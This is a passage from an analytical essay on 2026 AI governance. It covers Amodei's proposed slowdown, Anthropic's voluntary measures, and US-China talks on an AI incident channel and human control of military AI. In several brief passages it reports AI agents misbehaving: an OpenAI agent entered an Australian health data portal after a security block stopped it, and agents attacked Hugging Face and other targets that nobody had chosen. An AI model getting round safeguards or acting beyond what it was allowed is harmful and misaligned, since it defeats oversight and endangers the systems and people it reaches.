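| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or licensed firm, and regulators who can block training, internal use or release | Holds back some models by its own standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Six METR employees |
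| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or release above set levels of ability without matching gains in safety | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |

Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose. This is consistent with his argument, since a company that waits 90 days while its rivals wait none would soon fall behind. But it also means Anthropic has not tried following the rule he is asking for. He describes all the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

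The pacing principle is the vaguest. Amodei prefers limits on what models can do to limits on computing power, but he suggests no specific levels and would leave them to a qualified agency. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure ability, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes. A limit on ability is closer to the danger, but developers would have a stake in the test results.

Many people who want a ban thought the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting the bill to outlaw superintelligence that he wrote with Senator Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

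### Self-interest and sincerity

The Fudan analysts read the June statement mainly as a commercial strategy. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering on 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion and three days before it published the statement. The figures it cited as evidence of the danger, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, also showed investors how advanced its technology was. Five days later it released two new models. The analysts add that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter and became interested in a pause only when his company was at its most valuable. They also cite David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to get rules that would suppress cheaper competitors.

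Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have achieved little, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His explanation is reasonable, though he gave it three years after the letter.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. He argues that every part of it benefits Anthropic, which was already doing the testing it wanted the government to require of others, and that Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way. He thinks Amodei was worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public".

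Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, or $80,000, would eventually apply for one, and so would have a reason not to offend the company. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, so it can probably pay better than that. But Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it.

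Karpf wrote in September, before the November plan, and parts of that plan fit his theory less well. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would usually ask for one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded anyone who complied from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. His proposed law would also exempt smaller companies, so it wouldn't burden the start-ups that Sacks says Anthropic wants to suppress. His call for tighter controls on chip exports to China does serve Anthropic's interests, although he may also believe in it.

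The incidents support the reading that Amodei is sincere. He admits that Anthropic had similar, less severe ones, and watching agents attack targets that nobody had chosen is enough to alarm someone, with or without a share offering. Profit and alarm can also favor the same policy for years, in which case even Amodei may not know which matters more to him.

The two motives would lead Anthropic to act differently when a restriction falls on it and not on its rivals. One such restriction came in June 2026, two days after Axios reported that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, but objected that their safeguards were unusually effective and that competitors' models had the same capability. That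 objection may have been correct, so a clearer test would be whether Anthropic accepted a block that followed the kind of independent testing Amodei proposes, or lobbied to weaken the agency that imposed it.

A delay that continued past January while OpenAI or Google pulled ahead would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, especially if METR confirmed that Anthropic could have started on time. Making the 14-day wait permanent, with a penalty for breaking it, would also be stronger evidence. Anthropic may have to decide sooner because its own policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands under that policy. If Anthropic admitted that it had crossed the threshold, it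 would have a reason to slow down regardless of what anyone else does.

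## The slowdown proposal between Washington and Beijing in 2026

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on the dangers of AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in California the previous November. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, the rules that keep the most advanced American AI chips out of China.

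Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said later that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they expected less from AI than Americans did, so losing control of it seemed an abstract danger to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts this. He points out that Chinese researchers follow American work closely and complain that they lack the computing power to keep up. If he is right, the Chinese officials may have understood the danger but cared more about chips.

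In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao (2026) gives a friendlier account of the meeting, calling it a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a regular subject of talks between the two governments. Both accounts could be accurate, since governments can agree to keep discussing a subject without settling anything about it.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi confirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised to develop military AI prudently, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026). The statement was easy to make because neither government was likely to want a machine deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration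 to continue the talks, but found it uninterested.

### Talks before the call for a slowdown

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could break into the computer systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it one of the visit's three most important achievements.

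In early September the newsletter Pekingnology described the first of these talks as planned for the middle of the month. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while AI incidents multiplied. Dario Amodei's essay asking for a slowdown came out on 12 September, after the talks were planned, so it can't have caused them.

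### Both governments refuse

The call for a slowdown reached the two governments in public. Amodei followed his essay with a television interview, and Sam Altman asked the American government to help coordinate a slowdown. According to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Altman also suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The presidents were due to meet in Washington on 24 September. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, put the request in a form diplomats could use by asking the two countries to explore pacing during their planned dialogue.

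Both governments rejected the idea on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage and put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". His objection was narrower than Trump's opposition to any slowdown. Guo criticized how Americans were talking about the danger and said that China still wanted international rules. Two months earlier, Xi had warned that people could lose control of AI.

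Chinese officials may have thought less of the idea because it came from American companies, as in the experiments on reactive devaluation. But Amodei also gave them a substantial reason for suspicion when he repeated that same week that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some Chinese critics think a slowdown would protect the American lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing", published just as Chinese models were closing the gap. American critics fear a slowdown would erode that lead. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China wants limits because it is behind, and would try to speed up while everyone else slowed down.

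Each side could be right about a different kind of slowdown. Suppose that the United States is 12 months ahead and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. (Trump put the lead at a year or more in September. The rest is invented for illustration.)

| Arrangement | China reaches today's American level | China draws level with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | After 12 months | Never |
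| Both countries halve their pace | After 24 months | Never |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | After 12 months | After 12 months |
| Only the United States halves its pace | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| The same, with chip controls holding China to three-quarters of its pace | After 16 months | After 48 months |

Amodei asked for a "speed limit", which is closest to the second row. If both countries obeyed it, China would need twice as long to reach the present American level. The American critics worry about the fourth row, in which China signs and then ignores the limit. A ceiling on ability, as in the third row, would favour China much more than a speed limit, because China could catch up without breaking any rule.

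Chip controls make the speed limit less attractive to Beijing. The controls already restrict how fast Chinese companies can advance, and a speed limit would also restrict what they could gain from better methods, while the United States kept its chip controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi was unhappy with American efforts to contain Chinese technology and saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of power.

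Supporters of the controls can reply that the lead allows the United States to slow down without being overtaken. In the last two rows, the controls double the time that the United States could run at half pace before China caught up. With a three-month lead and no controls, it would have only six months. On this view, a government that wants to slow down safely should first make sure that no rival is close behind, so Amodei's two requests are consistent.

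That is a good reason for Washington to slow down, but it gives Beijing no reason to join. The argument is also strongest if China doesn't join, since two countries that both kept a verified limit would need a lead only as insurance against cheating. A proposal written to win China's agreement would probably have offered to relax some controls in return for inspections. Amodei had no power to offer this and didn't want to. He may have considered the controls more reliable than a Chinese promise, and he could have believed that while sincerely wanting both countries to slow down.

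The controls may also be losing their value in negotiations. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in chipmaking. If he is right about both, the controls still slow China down, but offering to sell it more H200s would win Washington few concessions.

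### China's proposals for governing AI

China has also made broad proposals. In Shanghai in July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan called for international cooperation, shared technology and common rules.

Dodge and Hochberg call the organisation "a parallel-institution play", meaning a body that would compete with the British and American institutes that test frontier models, under rules that Beijing would set. They expect China to use it to gain technology and delay the leader. As a warning they cite Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear knowledge for peaceful purposes and sometimes helped countries build weapons. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains these arguments, and they edited it.)

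They also argue that inspectors can't police AI, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing attack. They consider computing power, trained models and engineers unsuited to numerical limits. Yet they want the United States to control exports of chips, including those already in circulation, as well as cloud access and talent. A government that could track chips well enough to deny them to China would have solved part of the problem of verifying a treaty. This weakens the claim that nobody can count the inputs, although the comparison isn't exact, because export controls don't need China's consent.

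MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reads Chinese statements much more favourably, as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. It quotes Xi's July 2026 speech, in which he said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI also points to China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, whose leaders include scientists who have warned that AI could cause human extinction.

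MIRI chose statements that support the case for its treaty. None of them commits China to a limit on its own companies, so they are weak evidence that it would accept one. The safety institute is slightly stronger evidence because someone had to set it up and staff it, but its scientists don't decide what the government will sign.

Both readings could be true. China's leaders could fear losing control of AI and also want to write the rules, much as Washington did with atomic energy in 1946. Better evidence would be a Chinese draft that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, or an American offer to join the organisation if it allowed such inspections.

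Chinese specialists also link safety to chips. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a state-linked research institute in Beijing. In *中美AI博弈*, she recommends starting with risk management, such as notifying each other of major incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios together. She accepts that the countries will keep competing but wants boundaries: neither should cut the other's supply chains, military uses should be limited, and international rules could cap the competition or mark "red lines". The supply-chain boundary would rule out much of American chip policy. Amodei wanted a slowdown with chip controls, while Li wants safety cooperation without them, so each asks the other country to give way on the point that divided the two delegations in Geneva.

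### What the two governments agreed

The September summit went ahead ten days after the two refusals. Beforehand, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng spent eight hours in New York with Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda. That probably made agreement easier, because the Chinese delegation in Geneva had wanted to talk almost entirely about those controls.

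According to the White House account of the summit, released on 25 September, the governments set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They called both "super intelligence" arrangements, using Trump's new name for AI of every kind, so the term doesn't mean they were discussing the systems campaigners want to ban. China's account was similar. Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

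Trump made clear that the channel would not slow anyone down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also had doubts about sharing information, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The governments met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main results came out in interviews and remarks to the press:

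| Date | Agreement | Who announced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | How anyone would check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents count |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions | Bessent, the next day | Which decisions, and how involved |
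| 19 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, the next day | Almost everything |

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the second version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small skirmish. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

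VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same week, their diplomats attended the conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where the United States opposed binding rules and China had abstained on the vote to negotiate them. An unwritten understanding about "major" operations was easier for both governments to accept than binding rules.

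Trump mentioned the guardrails the following day in a press briefing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could hold both positions if the guardrails were a private arrangement between two leaders, but they would then last only as long as both leaders wanted to keep them.

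### What the agreements would require

The incident channel would be useful only if governments learn about incidents in time. CCTV reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 after a security block had stopped it. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August and told Australia on 10 September. A channel between Washington and Beijing couldn't have carried a warning in June, because neither government knew. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, makes this point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

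Washington and Beijing had settled little about how their AI incident channel would work by late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating. Wang thought it was still only a concept and that the two sides disagreed about who would decide what counted as a serious national security threat. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

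One government could keep an incident secret, and the other government would often have no way of knowing. But this matters less than secret cheating on a slowdown would. If China failed to report that one of its agents had shut down an American hospital, the United States would be no worse off than it was without the channel. Either government can therefore join even if it completely distrusts the other.

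The military understanding would be harder to apply than it sounds. According to Wang, who relies on a CNN report of 18 September, American special operations analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapon parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was unaware of the case.

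Humans were involved throughout, so the operation would have complied with either version of Bessent's rule until it went wrong. One person prevented the boarding by deciding to check the evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Requiring a person to approve each attack does little good if that person has ten seconds to decide and only the machine's report to go on.

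### How much the larger demand mattered

The idea of an emergency channel was at least four months old when CNN published its story about the ship error, so the story can't explain why officials started discussing one. It may have made a channel easier to defend in public. Bessent and He met two days after the story appeared, and Wang arranges the dates in a way that suggests the error led to the September agreement, though he concedes that neither government has linked the two events.

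Mythos better explains why the talks resumed. Sullivan, a former official of the other party, noticed the administration's change of mind within weeks of the model's appearance, and serving officials gave Mythos as the reason. Both countries recognise the danger of a model that finds ways into banks and government databases, even if they disagree about superintelligence. The summer's incidents then gave them concrete events to plan for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone ordering it, and if they had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have assumed the attack was deliberate.

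The September call for a slowdown came too late to have started any of this. Older demands, such as the 2023 letter, may have helped by making the danger familiar, but in the three years that followed, the official dialogue that began in Geneva stalled after a single meeting. The September call could still have affected that month's result by making a hotline look modest. Trump accepted the hotline but refused a slowdown, which let him reassure people worried about AI and people worried about China in the same week. But he had been moving towards a channel since May, when there was no slowdown proposal for him to refuse.

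There is also little sign that the call did harm. If it had made Beijing more suspicious, Chinese officials could easily have postponed the dialogue after 14 September. They continued it, even though, according to Wang, American agencies had also accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of copying American models. Trump's objection to guardrails lasted about two months. KJZZ reports that by the time he changed his language, growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against unlimited data centre construction. Those domestic pressures seem more likely to have prompted the change than an essay he had mocked.

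The call therefore seems to have been mostly irrelevant to the small steps. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a reason at a panel discussion reported by VOA. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and the September results may be near the most that such a relationship allows. If so, a better-designed slowdown would probably have failed too. Records of the delegations' discussions in New York could change this assessment, especially if they show that one side raised pacing and the other asked for terms.

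On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its limits on chips, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent had said the previous week that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest form of verification, since knowing how a rival tests its models makes it easier to judge the rival's claims that they are safe. Sharing these methods could also help the rival improve its models, which is why Trump's reluctance to "open it up" may matter more than his support for guardrails.

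The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In other remarks, reported in Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), he said only that China would be represented, without saying by whom.
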